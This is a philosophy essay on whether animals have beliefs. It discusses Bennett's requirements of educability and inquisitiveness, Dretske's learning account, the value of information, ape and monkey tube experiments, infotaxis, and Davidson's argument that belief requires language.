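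According to Bennett, we need to explain why the animal has many mechanisms *that make it a food-getter*, and the explanation has to mention that they do this. Discovering that the mechanisms had a common cause would not help. One enormous mutation might have produced them all at once, just as one bad dream might have caused all of Joe's hatreds. Having seen some of the mechanisms at work, we would still have no reason to expect others that also get food.

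Evolution can explain why the animal has these mechanisms. Mutation produced many mechanisms in its ancestors, and these survived because they got their owners food. If selection kept the mechanisms for running and swimming for that reason, it may well have kept one for digging too. A designer who put the mechanisms in so that the animal would get food would explain them equally well.

If an animal has food as a goal and can learn from experience which movements get food in which circumstances, we can expect it to use methods we have never seen it use. Evolution can support the same kind of prediction, but on different assumptions about the past. An evolutionary prediction can ignore what has happened to this particular animal but assumes that many of its ancestors met the same kind of situation. A prediction based on learning assumes that the animal itself has met the situation, or one similar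 enough for it to generalise from.

Bennett described two imaginary creatures to show that either evolution or learning is enough on its own. One is the frozen animal, which evolved but can't learn. The other is the offspring of animals that can learn. Through a wildly improbable set of mutations, it has a goal its parents lacked and many mechanisms for achieving it. The mechanisms are there by coincidence, so evolution doesn't explain why they serve the goal. But the offspring inherited the ability to learn, which extends to the new goal, so we can still use the goal to predict what it will do. Bennett concluded that talk of thoughts and wants is "founded on the disjunction of learning and evolution".

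An observer can start making predictions about an animal without knowing its history. Someone who has seen one animal get food in forty different ways already has good evidence that the pattern is not a coincidence, because coincidences on that scale are very rare. Bennett's argument is about what must be true for the observer to be right to rely on the pattern.

### Has Bennett given up the requirement?

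In the 1993 paper, thoughts and wants can explain the behavior of a creature that evolved but can't learn. This seems to weaken what Bennett said about educability in 1976, especially since the paper uses the words "belief" and "desire" freely, not only for animals that learn.

In the 1991 paper, he answers that educability has two separate roles. It helps raise registration to the level of belief, as he had said in the book. He now adds that it has a "stand-by structural role", because where there has been no evolution or design, nothing could have even a low-level goal unless it could learn. Evolution makes this second role unnecessary for the frozen animal, which pursues goals in light of what it registers. But "believes" might still be too strong a word for it.

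This is consistent, but it leaves the claim about belief with little support. The argument from prediction does not favour learning over evolution. In 1991 Bennett defended the original claim by saying that conceptual intuitions had guided him, and he thought they had done so well. But in the same section he wrote that intuitions are not worth much for deciding whether an evolved but unteachable animal thinks and wants, because such cases are too marginal. If so, they can't be worth much for deciding whether the same animal has beliefs.

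Bennett said that educability does for an individual what evolutionary adaptability does for a species. He did not use this comparison to defend the learning requirement, but it suggests a better defence. An animal that cannot learn snaps at flies because snapping fed its ancestors, whereas an animal that has learned to snap does so because snapping fed that animal itself. In the first case, as with the leaps of Dennett's gazelle, the reason for the behaviour need not be the animal's own. If beliefs are meant to be among a creature's own reasons for what it does, it may matter whether the creature learned its responses from its own experience.

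### Dretske and Saidel on learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske developed an idea of this kind in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Lockery and Stich (1989) set out his view and then criticise it in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*. Dretske wanted to know how reasons could explain what people do if biology can explain every movement of their bodies. When a man walks to the kitchen because he thinks there is a beer in the fridge, signals from his nervous system contract his muscles, and it is not obvious what is left for his belief to explain.

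Dretske's solution depends on distinguishing what triggers a process from what explains its structure. Suppose a garage door opens whenever the day gets hot. The triggering explanation is that heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, the strip closes a circuit, and a motor raises the door. The structuring explanation is the reason someone connected the thermostat to a garage door instead of a furnace. Perhaps the owner found that opening the door cools the house, or wanted the dog to be able to get out in warm weather.

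He also needed to explain how an inner state can be about something. One state of affairs *indicates* another, in his sense, if the two are strongly correlated. An unusually wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year. A state *represents* something only if indicating that thing is its function. The thermostat's strip has the function of indicating the temperature because an engineer used it for that purpose. An animal has no engineer, so something else has to give its states their functions.

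Dretske thought that learning could turn an internal state into a representation. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. Some state in the rat's brain already correlates with the light, but at first it has no effect on the rat's paws. After the rat happens to press the lever several times while the light is on, and gets food each time, the state begins to cause pressing. It gains control of the movement *because* it indicates that the light is on, which is when pressing brings food. According to Dretske, the state now has the function of indicating that the light is on, and so represents it. He counted the result as a belief, or at least a proto-belief, because he understood beliefs as inner maps by which we steer.

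Dretske gave learning a more basic role than Bennett did. Bennett thought an animal's present relations to its surroundings can justify attributing a certain content to it, and that learning or evolution then explains why the attribution supports predictions. Dretske thought the content comes from the learning itself. Bennett noted in 1993 that Dennett had argued at length against Dretske on this point, because Dennett wanted evolution to be the foundation. If Bennett is right that either learning or evolution can provide what explanation needs, an argument for one is not an argument against the other.

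Dretske and Bennett also differ over when the learning has to happen. In Dretske's account, a state gets its function from past learning, whereas Bennett's educability is an ability that an animal has now. An animal can have either without the other.

In *Attributing mental representations to animals*, a chapter in a collection that Lurz (2009) edited, the philosopher Eric Saidel argued that beliefs and desires properly explain an agent's behaviour towards a goal if the agent can learn in relation to that goal. Human behaviour meets this test, and he argued from evolution and from scientists' observations that some animal behaviour does too.

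On this test, an animal must be able to learn relative to the particular goal that its behaviour serves. Suppose that the fly-catcher learns where it is safe to sleep but goes on snapping at windblown bark all its life, whatever the results. It can learn relative to the goal of safety but not, as far as we can see, relative to the goal of eating flies. Under Saidel's test, we could then explain where it sleeps by its beliefs, but not why it snaps. Bennett was more lenient and thought that rich enough behaviour elsewhere could make it reasonable to treat the snapping as involving beliefs too. Saidel's restriction seems right if learning is what makes the difference, because learning about something else does not make the snapping any more responsive to experience. Bennett had a similar restriction in mind for his improbable offspring, whose ability to learn had to extend to its new goal.

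### The objection from simple conditioning

If learning gives a state its meaning, very simple animals have meaningful states. Lockery and Stich looked in the sea slug *Aplysia* for the mechanism Dretske described. *Aplysia* pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Separate sensory neurons respond to touches on different parts of the siphon and connect to the motor neurons that withdraw the gill. If experimenters repeatedly pair activity in one of these sensory neurons with a shock to the tail, that neuron comes to produce a stronger withdrawal, but unpaired neurons do not. The change takes place at the connection between the sensory and motor neurons.

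This is classical conditioning, in which the shock comes whatever the animal does. The rat's training is operant conditioning, in which food depends on what the rat does. Lockery and Stich argued that the difference does not matter for Dretske's purposes, since in both cases one inner state out of many gains control of a movement because of what it indicates. They also thought it did not matter that the slug's connections already existed and only became stronger. They concluded that the biology suited Dretske's account quite well.

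Their objection was that the account does not describe anything much like a belief. People's beliefs can be very specific. Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good person for him to marry, but he did not believe that his mother would be, though they were the same woman. A man can believe that the stone in his wife's ring is a diamond without knowing how to tell a diamond from a fake. Indication is much less specific, because a state that correlates with one thing usually correlates with many others. The wide tree ring may also indicate that it rained a lot that year.

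Lockery and Stich developed the problem with an example Dretske had used. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from the milkweed they eat, and a bird that has eaten a few soon learns to avoid them. Viceroy butterflies don't contain the substance, but the bird avoids them too because they look like monarchs. The state that makes the bird avoid them correlates with monarchs, with monarchs and viceroys together, and with foul-tasting monarchs in particular, so it could represent any of the three. By Dretske's reasoning it must represent only the foul-tasting monarchs, since they explain why the state came to cause avoidance.

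They found this answer implausible and compared the bird to a rat that gets food only some of the times it presses a lever with the light on. By the same reasoning, the rat's state would represent only the flashes of light that came with food. But nothing in the rat distinguishes these flashes from the others, and it keeps pressing during flashes that bring no food, so it is much more natural to say that the rat has learned about the light. If a state instead represents everything that triggers it, the bird's state represents viceroys as much as monarchs, and the bird can never be mistaken about either. This can't be an account of belief, because beliefs can be false.

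This is a strong objection to the idea that learning a single response is *enough* for belief, but it does not show that a believer could do without learning. Bennett can accept most of it. If the bird keeps away from butterflies only because of the pattern on their wings, he would see no need to mention thoughts. Suppose the bird also keeps away when it smells milkweed on a butterfly or sees another bird spit one out, and that it eats viceroys whenever it can tell them apart. Then the best description of what it avoids is "something that will taste foul", and it makes a mistake when it passes up a harmless viceroy. The bird's other behaviour towards butterflies settles this, just as the fly-catcher's other behaviour towards flies and bark could show what it was after. Nothing the bird does would reveal distinctions as fine as the one between Jocasta and Oedipus's mother, but Bennett never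 claimed that an animal's thoughts were so determinate.

Learning can also help to show that the bird was mistaken. After enough encounters, it might notice a small difference between the two butterflies and begin to eat viceroys. This change makes sense if the bird had been trying to avoid a foul taste all along and had mistaken viceroys for butterflies with that taste. A bird that could not learn would not give us this evidence, although its behaviour might reveal its mistakes in other ways. This is probably the best reason to connect belief with the ability to learn. When a creature can learn which clues to trust, its states are sometimes wrong by our standards, but its errors also affect what it does afterwards.

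Lockery and Stich did think that Dretske had found something useful for the study of animals. A complete account of a rat's circuitry will not explain why it presses the lever when its identical twin does not. We also need to know what has happened to each of them. They left it to further research to decide whether any richer notion, such as belief, would help explain animal behaviour.

### Losing the ability to learn, and ignoring the evidence

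Suppose a fox has spent years learning to hunt rabbits. An injury then destroys her ability to learn anything new but leaves all her existing responses intact, so the next morning she hunts exactly as she did the day before. If belief strictly required the ability to learn, she would have lost all her beliefs overnight, which is hard to accept.

Bennett could reply that the fox has lost only part of what makes the difference between registering and believing. We can answer more fully with the argument from prediction. She responds as she does because those responses got her food, so her goal still helps us predict how she will react to any clue she met before the injury, including clues we never saw her use. We can no longer predict that she will learn to cope with something new. Dretske's account presumably leads to the same conclusion, since the injury does not change how her inner states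 came to control her movements.

The drawback of this reply is that it makes *having learned* matter as much as being able to learn. Nor can a history of learning fully replace the ability. Bennett's improbable offspring has no history that explains its first responses, yet Bennett allowed us to explain some of its later behaviour by its goal because it can learn. The fox's case also weakens as the rabbits change their habits, because more of her responses will be out of date and she will become more like a frozen animal. If the injury has also taken away withdrawal, so that she keeps digging at a burrow after seeing that it is empty, it is much less clear that she believes there is a rabbit inside.

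People who are able to learn sometimes refuse to. A man might be convinced that his neighbour is poisoning his well. When laboratory tests find nothing, he decides that the laboratory is part of the plot. He clearly has a belief, even though no evidence will change it.

One can reply that educability is required of believers, but not of each of their beliefs. Bennett defended a similar position about where beliefs come from in *Why is Belief Involuntary?*. The philosopher Bernard Williams had argued that nobody could acquire a belief at will, because a belief about the world must have a regular connection with perception. Bennett thought this requirement was too strong. In his view, beliefs about the world must "usually, centrally, and basically" result from what the senses take in, but a state that arises in some other way can still be a belief if it combines with the person's desires and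 other beliefs to produce behaviour.

Bennett imagined a community called Credam, whose members can make themselves believe something by willing it and then forget that they have done so. They can do this only with ideas they already thought had some evidence, and if one of them finds out how he got such a belief, he usually loses it. Bennett did not think anyone could acquire beliefs in this way, but he denied that Williams had shown it was impossible.

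Bennett was discussing how beliefs arise, but his reasoning also applies to how they survive evidence against them. The man with the well wants to stay alive and thinks the water in the shop is safe, so his conviction leads him to buy bottled water there. Beliefs work this way, and he forms and revises most of his other beliefs in the usual way. The reply would not apply to someone who ignored all evidence about everything. Such a person could not find the door or get out of the way of a car, and we would struggle to say that he registered anything, let alone believed it.

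Ackerman raised a different kind of difficulty, about which arguments Bennett is entitled to use. Suppose an opponent doubts that belief needs any grounding in behaviour. Bennett might answer that believers are educable and that learning shows in what they do. Ackerman pointed out that this answer would beg the question, because Bennett had included educability in his account precisely to help ground belief in behaviour. She is right, and the argument from prediction would not persuade the opponent either, because it assumes that attributions of belief must help to explain behaviour.

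However, one reason to require something like educability does not start from behaviour. A belief is meant to fit the way things are, and if no evidence could ever affect any of a creature's states, it is hard to see in what sense those states are meant to fit anything. But this reason supports requiring withdrawal more than educability as a whole, since an animal might give up each bit of bark as soon as it smelled wood and still never learn to distrust the sight that misled it.

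## Why might belief require seeking information?

A creature can learn a great deal without seeking information. Bennett discussed an experiment in which Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney recorded one vervet monkey's alarm calls and played them through hidden loudspeakers when that monkey was out of sight and there was no danger. After a few false alarms, the other monkeys stopped responding normally to that kind of call from that monkey. Bennett thought this showed only that experience can change the monkeys' responses, as it can in almost any animal. The monkeys did not have to do anything to find out whether the caller was reliable, because the researchers brought them the evidence. A monkey that half trusted a call and climbed to where it could see the ground would be seeking information.

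Bennett called this kind of information-seeking inquisitiveness. He seems to have used the idea less in later work than he used educability. In *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition* (Bennett, 1978), he wrote that the higher animals qualify as conscious because of their "flexibility, adaptability, educability", more than the size of their store of responses. He imagined a complex hard-wired device that could keep up a pilot's side of a simple radio conversation but could not be taught anything, and he denied that it would be conscious. He did not say whether the device would ever ask a question.

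The rest of his theory suggests why asking might matter. In his paper on why belief is involuntary, Bennett offered a rough formula, adapted from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite: a creature believes that P if it is disposed to behave in ways that would satisfy its desires if P were true. A fox hunting a rabbit, for example, digs in whichever of two burrows she believes it is in. Suppose that she sniffs at both burrows first. Sniffing only delays her meal, whichever burrow the rabbit is in, so neither belief explains why she does it. She sniffs because she isn't sure where the rabbit is.

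Bennett said his formula needed many qualifications, including one for degrees of belief, and the sniffing fox is a case where that one is needed. The fox also illustrates what inquisitiveness adds to educability. Learning can show that a creature was wrong before, but looking for information can show that it was ignorant, which is different from being wrong or having no information-bearing states at all.

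A system can gather information without being inquisitive in this sense. A radar dish that turns once every few seconds collects information about the sky, but it turns at the same rate whether or not the last sweep left anything unclear. A creature's looking reveals its ignorance only if the looking depends on what the creature already registers.

### When is it worth looking?

Decision theory gives a more exact account of when a creature should look. The *expected value of information* is the best expected payoff after looking, minus the best expected payoff without looking, minus whatever the creature gives up to look. The payoff after looking is an average over everything the creature might find, assuming it does the best thing in each case.

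Suppose a predator has chased its prey into one of two holes and can try only one before the prey escapes. The prey would provide 10 units of food. It is in the left hole with probability 0.6 and otherwise in the right. If the predator guesses, it should go left, which yields 6 units on average. Looking first would always reveal the correct hole and guarantee 10 units, but it takes time and effort equivalent to 1 unit, which leaves 9. The value of looking is therefore 9 − 6 = 3 units.

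If the probability that the prey is on the left rises to 0.95, guessing yields 9.5 and looking still yields 9. Looking is then half a unit worse, even though the guess could still be wrong. The two options are equally good at a probability of 0.9.

More generally, let V be the value of the prey, *p* the probability that it is in the likelier hole, and *c* the cost of a perfect look. The value of looking is then

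V(1 − *p*) − *c*.

By guessing, the predator loses on average the value of the prey times the probability that the guess is wrong. Looking is worthwhile when this loss is greater than the effort of looking. A creature that looks when it is worthwhile will therefore look more when it is less certain, when there is more to gain, and when looking is easier. If the prey were worth 30 units and looking took 1 unit of effort, looking would be worthwhile even with a 0.95 probability of guessing right, because 30 × 0.05 − 1 = 0.5.

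Most looks are less reliable than this. Suppose that a glance points to the correct hole 80 per cent of the time. When the probability that the prey is on the left is 0.6, the predator does best to go wherever the glance points. This yields 8 units on average, or 7 after subtracting 1 for the effort of looking, which is still more than guessing yields. When the probability is 0.85, the same glance is useless even if it takes no effort, because the predator should go left whichever way it points. Even if it points right, the prey is more likely to be on the left, since the chance of a misleading glance with the prey on the left is 0.17 and the chance of an accurate one with the prey on the right is only 0.12. Information has value in this sense only if it could change what the creature does.

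Evolution or learning could give an animal a tendency to look at roughly the times when looking is worth the effort, without the animal having to do these sums. An observer can test for this by changing how much evidence the animal has about where the food is, while keeping the food and the effort of looking the same. If the animal looks just as often either way, the looking is probably a fixed routine. A single glance would prove very little because, as Bennett pointed out, we can interpret one episode only by guessing what the animal would do on other occasions.

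### Apes and children looking into tubes

Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter (2001) ran a test of this kind with chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children in *Do Apes and Children Know What They Have Seen?* The experimenters hid a reward, food for the apes and stickers for the children, in one of two or three tubes, and then let the subject choose a tube. The subject saw where the reward went in only some trials. The experimenters also varied whether the subject could see through the tubes and whether it had to wait before choosing. They recorded which tube it chose, but they were more interested in whether it looked inside any of the tubes first.

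Most of the apes and children looked more often when they had not seen where the reward went. They also searched efficiently more often than they looked too little or too much. With three tubes, a subject that has not seen the reward being hidden has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly, so it has a lot to gain from looking. But once it has found the reward, or has found two of the tubes empty, it can't learn anything useful by looking again.

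*Rhesus Monkeys Discriminate Between Knowing and Not Knowing* (Hampton, Zivin and Murray, 2004) reports a similar pattern. Monkeys chose between four opaque tubes, and on half of the trials they had watched the experimenter put the food in. Most monkeys chose without looking on those trials, but when they had not watched, they often made the effort to look down the tubes first, which made their choices more accurate.

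The title of the monkey study suggests that the animals know something about their own minds, but this is disputed. An ape may look because it realises that it doesn't know where the food is. It may also look merely because it is uncertain about the food, without thinking about its own knowledge. An even simpler explanation is that an ape that saw the food go into a tube is already set to reach for that tube. An ape that didn't see this is not set to reach anywhere, so it moves around and bends down until it sees food, and then takes it.

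*Do Apes Know That They Could Be Wrong?* (Call 2010) reports some evidence against the simplest explanation. Apes were more likely to check the tubes when the food was of higher quality, even if they had seen where it was hidden. Call compared this to a traveller who knows that her passport is in her bag but checks again on the way to the airport. An ape that has seen the food hidden is already set to reach for a tube, so the simplest explanation gives it no reason to look. The value of information does give it a reason, because a small chance of error matters more when there is more to lose. But better food might also make apes more excited and active, which would lead to more looking too. It would help to know whether the extra looking is directed at the tubes that could show where the food is or spread over everything nearby.

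None of this shows that the apes think about their own ignorance, because both explanations that involve uncertainty predict that an ape will look more when its evidence is poor or the food is better. A common rule in animal psychology is to always choose the explanation that attributes less sophisticated mental states. Bennett came to regard this rule as useful advice about what to expect on our planet, not as a deep truth. He thought researchers should test explanations that predict different behaviour, and choose the less complex of two that predict the same behaviour unless the added complexity is needed to explain something else. By this standard, the tube experiments support the claim that apes are uncertain about the food, but not that they know they are ignorant.

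In *Meta-Cognition in Animals* (2008), the philosopher Peter Carruthers similarly argued that weak or conflicting beliefs and desires could explain the animals' behaviour in such experiments, even if they had no thoughts about those beliefs. Bennett had recommended in 1978 that chimpanzee researchers set aside the difference between knowing and guessing until they had better evidence that chimpanzees have any beliefs about beliefs. Ten years later, he still found no persuasive evidence of this, and he doubted that anything except language could show that a creature thinks of *itself* as having thoughts.

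A system can be inquisitive without being interested in the state of its own knowledge. For example, if an ape looks into a tube because it is unsure where the food is, it is acting to get information about the food.

### Does seeking information presuppose belief?

Using information-seeking to explain belief risks circularity. Seeking information seems to mean wanting to know something, and perhaps only a creature that already has beliefs can want to know things.

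We can define inquiry without mentioning belief or knowledge by describing it in terms of registration, as with goals. Suppose a system registers neither that going left will bring food nor that going right will. It is inquisitive about which way will bring food if it then tends to act in ways that lead it to register one or the other.

The definition is easy to satisfy, so it needs something like the unity condition. If an animal bends down whenever there is a screen in front of it, the screen may simply trigger the movement. But an animal might look for food after a screen has blocked its view, after darkness or a long delay, or when a smell points one way and a sound the other, and it might do so by bending, sniffing, pulling the screen aside, or waiting for the prey to move. If all these episodes have in common is that the animal lacked information about where the food was and did something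 likely to supply it, then we need to mention the missing information to explain them. The tube experiments provide some of this variety, but most of the looking in them is of one kind.

In *Question-Directed Attitudes* (2013), the philosopher Jane Friedman argued that some attitudes, including wondering, curiosity and suspended judgement, have questions as their contents. People can believe *that* a rabbit is in the left burrow, but it makes no sense to say that they wonder that it is there. They wonder *whether* it is there, or *where* it is. A fox that wonders which of two burrows the rabbit is in would need to represent both possibilities, but would not have to believe either of them. If Friedman is right, inquiry requires states with content, but an inquirer does not need to believe an answer first.

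Friedman (2019) connected inquiry and belief in another way, arguing in *Inquiry and Belief* that to believe an answer is to treat the question as settled, so one should not believe an answer while still inquiring into the question. This seems about right in the example of the two holes when the prey is worth 10 units. The predator stops looking and goes left at 0.95 confidence, as we would expect if it believed the prey was there. But when the prey is worth 30 units, the predator should look at the same confidence. It would be odd if it believed that a small rabbit was in the left hole but could not believe this of a large one on the same evidence.

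In his paper on involuntary belief, Bennett used "believe" to mean "regard as highly likely". He considered a fair lottery with a thousand entrants, each with a 0.999 probability of losing. If high probability is enough for belief, someone can reasonably believe of each entrant that he or she will lose, but can't reasonably believe that nobody will win. Bennett saw why people might respond that they don't really *accept* that a particular entrant will lose. He agreed that accepting something is different from thinking it very likely, and he used "belief" for the second because he needed a convenient word for it.

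Suppose one of the entrants checks the results. He is almost certain that he has lost, but the prize is large enough that it makes sense to look. Friedman can say that the entrant does not yet believe he has lost, whereas on Bennett's usage he does. This is partly a disagreement about the word "belief". Bennett's usage seems more helpful for animals, because we can observe them looking more or less often as the evidence and the stakes change, but we don't observe a moment at which they close the question.

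Carruthers has argued that attitudes to questions are among the most basic that animals have. In *Basic Questions* (2018), he argued that curiosity is a separate kind of attitude, directed at a question, that leads a creature to look, listen or explore. He rejected the usual view that a curious creature wants knowledge or true beliefs, and argued that a creature can be curious without any concept of knowledge or belief.

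This resembles his explanation of surprise, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose someone thinks there is a coin in her pocket and finds the pocket empty. On this account, she can be surprised if a mechanism in her detects the conflict between "there is a coin" and "there is no coin" and makes her more alert, widens her eyes and turns her attention to the pocket. She does not have to notice that one of her beliefs was false. Turning her attention to the pocket is already close to looking for more information.

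If Carruthers is right, curiosity does not have to serve an immediate practical purpose either. A chimpanzee who has had a large mirror beside her cage for a few days usually begins to use it to examine parts of her body that she can't see directly. Bennett thought she seemed to have a general interest in her own body. He compared her with pigeons that B. F. Skinner and his colleagues had trained to peck at blue spots. The pigeons learned to use a mirror to find blue spots on their own breasts, but they were only responding as they had been trained to respond to any blue spot. What the chimpanzee gains is less clear. She may be picking up information that will be useful later, or curiosity may make finding things out rewarding in itself. In either case, an observer who calculated the value of information from food and effort alone could not always predict when she would look.

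### Can something seek information without having beliefs?

*"Infotaxis" as a Strategy for Searching Without Gradients* (Massimo Vergassola, Emmanuel Villermaux and Boris Shraiman, 2007) describes a search rule that seeks information in a very pure form. Bacteria can find food by moving towards higher concentrations of a chemical. A moth following a scent over a long distance can't do this, because moving air breaks the scent into scattered patches. The moth may detect nothing for a while, then get a brief whiff, and it can't tell directly from either which way to go.

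A searcher that uses infotaxis keeps a map of how likely the source is to be in each place. Whenever it detects the scent, it updates the map using a model of how scent travels. It also updates the map when it detects nothing, since that makes nearby places upwind less likely. It then calculates how much it expects each possible move to reduce its uncertainty about the source's location. If the source is in the place it moves to, the uncertainty falls to zero. Otherwise, the searcher will probably still learn something from how often it detects the scent there. It weights these outcomes by their probabilities and makes the move with the largest expected reduction.

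The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely and zero when one is certain. In computer simulations, the searcher found the source efficiently, and its path included zigzags and sideways sweeps like those of flying moths. (This does not show that moths keep such a map. A moth that flew upwind when it smelled the scent and swept from side to side when it lost it could take a similar path.)

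Infotaxis is a problem for the view that seeking information is enough for belief. The searcher acts to get information it lacks, and its actions depend on how uncertain it is. Yet a short program can carry out infotaxis, and few people would say that the program believes anything.

One reply is that the searcher is not educable enough. It can change its estimate of where the source is, but not its model of how scent travels. If a wall diverts the wind, the searcher will keep misreading the scent no matter how often it fails. This reply works only if belief requires learning which clues to trust, and not merely withdrawing a particular registration in response to evidence.

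The unity condition provides a better reply. The searcher's inputs are all detections or non-detections of one scent, and its outputs are all steps in some direction. A single mechanism links its past detections and positions to its next step. The mechanism is sophisticated, but we don't have to group the detections as evidence of a source and the steps as ways of reaching it.

The infotaxis searcher also has very little use for what it finds out. Its search ends when it finds the source, while a fox that finds out where a rabbit is can dig for it, wait for it to come out, or leave it until her cubs are hungry. The searcher scores information only by how much it reduces uncertainty, which can differ from what the information is worth to a creature with other goals. In the example of the two holes, a look that reveals for certain where the rabbit is provides about 0.97 bits of information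 when the likelier hole has a probability of 0.6, and about 0.29 bits when it has a probability of 0.95. Both looks provide information, but the second isn't worth taking.

The searcher's map has some of the structure of belief. It represents possible locations of the source, it can be wrong, and it changes in response to evidence. These are good reasons to say that the searcher registers something about the source, and someone might go further and call the map a set of beliefs with different strengths. But the same reasons would apply if the searcher never chose its own path and somebody else carried it around. Seeking information makes the map more accurate, but doesn't make it a different kind of state.

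### Can someone have beliefs without seeking information?

Imagine a woman who never tries to find anything out. When the kettle whistles, she makes tea. If she sees rain, she takes an umbrella, and if someone tells her the rain has stopped, she leaves it behind. She learns from her mistakes. But she never asks a question, opens a cupboard to see what is inside, or goes to the window to check the weather. It seems obvious that she has beliefs, for example that the water is boiling.

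Bennett's own rough formula supports this. Its condition is that the woman behaves in ways that would satisfy her desires if the water were boiling, and it doesn't require her to seek information. That requirement also doesn't follow from his view that beliefs usually come from the senses, since someone can take in a great deal without looking for it.

A defender of the requirement might reply, as with the man and his well, that a believer can be incurious about one subject, whereas the woman is incurious about everything. A man who leaves his medical results unopened may be very curious about everything else. His refusal to look suggests that he is uncertain, since he would have less reason to avoid the envelope if he already knew what was in it.

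A woman who is not at all inquisitive is harder to imagine than it first appears. People move their eyes to see things more clearly, turn towards noises and feel for the next step in the dark. A woman who did these things would be inquisitive to some extent. Without them, she would miss much of what happened around her and bump into things, so she would have fewer beliefs and more false ones. But she could still believe that the water was boiling if she happened to hear the kettle whistle.

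Perhaps, also, she would look if it were worthwhile, but it never is. A creature that could see everything it needed without effort would never need to seek information, but it could still have the tendency to do so. To rule this out, suppose the woman has the same choice as the predator, at a probability of 0.6, and she guesses even though looking would gain her 3 units.

This does not show that she is certain, or that she has no beliefs about where the prize is. Suppose we offer her a third option, a guaranteed 8 units. Guessing is worth 6 units when the probability is 0.6 and 9.5 when it is 0.95. If she takes the 8 in the first case but goes left in the second, her choices reflect how confident she is. She then has degrees of belief, and we have found them without her looking at anything. Her failure to look might come from laziness, in which case it is evidence about her desires.

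So inquisitiveness is not strictly necessary for belief, and other behaviour can sometimes provide evidence of uncertainty instead. The best remaining argument for it is that beliefs are meant to fit the world, and inquisitiveness gives a creature more control over whether its states do. If a creature is educable but not inquisitive, its mistakes last until something happens to correct them. An inquisitive creature can find its mistakes by checking before it acts, and can fill gaps in its information that would otherwise remain. This is a reason to think that inquisitiveness brings registration closer to belief, though a weaker one for a creature whose surroundings correct it promptly anyway.

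## Are language, structured thought or flexible use better tests?

The woman who never seeks information can still say that the water is boiling, while a fox that learns quickly and sniffs carefully at the burrows can't say where the rabbit is. Some philosophers think language matters far more for belief than educability or inquisitiveness. Others care less about language than about whether a creature can rearrange the parts of its thoughts, or how many things it can do with one piece of information. Any of these might be a better test than Bennett's, or might show what his leaves out.

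### Davidson's argument from surprise

The best-known argument for requiring language comes from Davidson's "Rational Animals" (1982), included in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson argues that to have beliefs, a creature must have the concept of belief, that is, be able to think of itself or others as believing things. To have that concept, it must have language. Davidson also held that a creature without beliefs could not have any other thoughts, so he concluded that animals do not think at all.

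Davidson supported the first step by appealing to surprise. If someone believes there is milk in the jug, she should be surprised to find it empty. He thought that to be surprised, she has to believe that her earlier belief was false, not just notice that there is no milk, and she can't believe that without the concepts of belief and falsity. If every believer can be surprised, and surprise always involves a thought about one's own beliefs, then every believer has the concept of belief.

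The step from the concept of belief to language is more speculative. To understand that a belief can be false, a creature must have the idea of facts that do not depend on what it thinks. Davidson suggested that a creature can get this idea only through *triangulation*, comparing its beliefs about something with another creature's. Florida State University's lecture notes, *Donald Davidson*, illustrate this with two monkeys that both respond to lions. One evening, in poor light, one monkey responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle, which gives the other an example of a mistaken response. A monkey living alone could make the same mistake and suffer for it, but it would have no other response to compare with its own. Davidson thought that comparing beliefs in this way requires attributing them to others, and that only a creature with language can do so.

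The philosopher Robert Lurz (1998) found a gap in Davidson's triangulation argument. Triangulation requires an animal to attribute a belief to another animal, but not to be justified in doing so. Davidson's other arguments show at most that we are never justified in attributing particular beliefs to animals that can't speak. We do so anyway, so it must be possible. If people can do this just by watching what an animal does, perhaps one animal can do it by watching another.

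Carruthers replies more directly to Davidson's argument from surprise. On his account, when the woman finds the jug empty, a mechanism in her responds to a conflict between two contents, that there is milk in the jug and that there is none. The mechanism does not represent that she believed either one. Her experience of surprise is her awareness of the effects, such as her sudden alertness and the shift of her attention to the jug. She may then think "I was wrong", but she was surprised before she had that thought.

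Experiments with infants fit this account well. The psychologist Karen Wynn (1992) hid a toy behind a screen while five-month-olds watched, then added a second. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. They seem to have expected two toys and reacted when they saw one, long before they could speak. Davidson could say that a longer look is not surprise in his sense, which requires thinking about one's own earlier beliefs. But then he needs another reason to think that all believers can be surprised, because it is only obvious that they react when things are not as they expected.

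Wellman's work raises a similar difficulty. If he is right, a two-year-old predicts what other people will do without using the concept of belief. Yet when she says the ball is under the bed and crawls there to get it, she presumably believes it is there. Davidson might answer that she has a simpler version of the concept, perhaps just the idea that things may not be as they seem. But the simpler he makes the concept, the harder it is to see why it should depend on language.

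Carruthers's reply also matters for revision, because a system can correct one of its states without thinking of that state as mistaken. When the fly-catcher smells wood and stops stalking a bit of bark, it drops a state that conflicts with new evidence. It doesn't have to represent that state as a state, let alone as a false one. Similarly, a dozen mouthfuls of bark can make it distrust drifting specks even if it never thinks about its record of errors. Revision does require the evidence to influence which of the conflicting contents is kept, so sensitivity to conflict is not sufficient. A mechanism that discarded one of the two at random would not be responding to evidence.

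A woman recovering from a fever may decide to distrust everything she came to believe while she was ill, whatever it was about. A creature without the concept of belief cannot do this, because it requires thinking of those beliefs as beliefs and remembering how one got them. The fly-catcher could at most learn to treat certain sights differently. So Davidson may have described what it takes to examine one's beliefs, but people have many beliefs that they never examine.

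### Beliefs that we cannot put into words

Stich thought there was a strong case that animals have beliefs, and he did not think they need the concept of belief to have them. We ordinarily explain behaviour by a rough theory in which perception and inference produce beliefs, deprivation produces desires, and beliefs and desires together produce further desires until one of them moves the body. A hungry dog that believes there is a bone in the next room may come to want to go there, unless it also believes it will get a shock if it does. The theory works for dogs much as it does for people. Stich thought it would be very strange, given our evolutionary links with other animals, if beliefs explained what people do but not what dogs do.

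In *Confronting Language, Representation, and Belief*, Andrews and Radenovic see little reason to think that belief requires language, but they think that only evidence about other animals themselves can show that our minds are continuous with theirs. They note that a new mutation could in principle have given humans an entirely new mental trait, so someone can accept natural selection and still think that human minds differ in kind from those of other animals.

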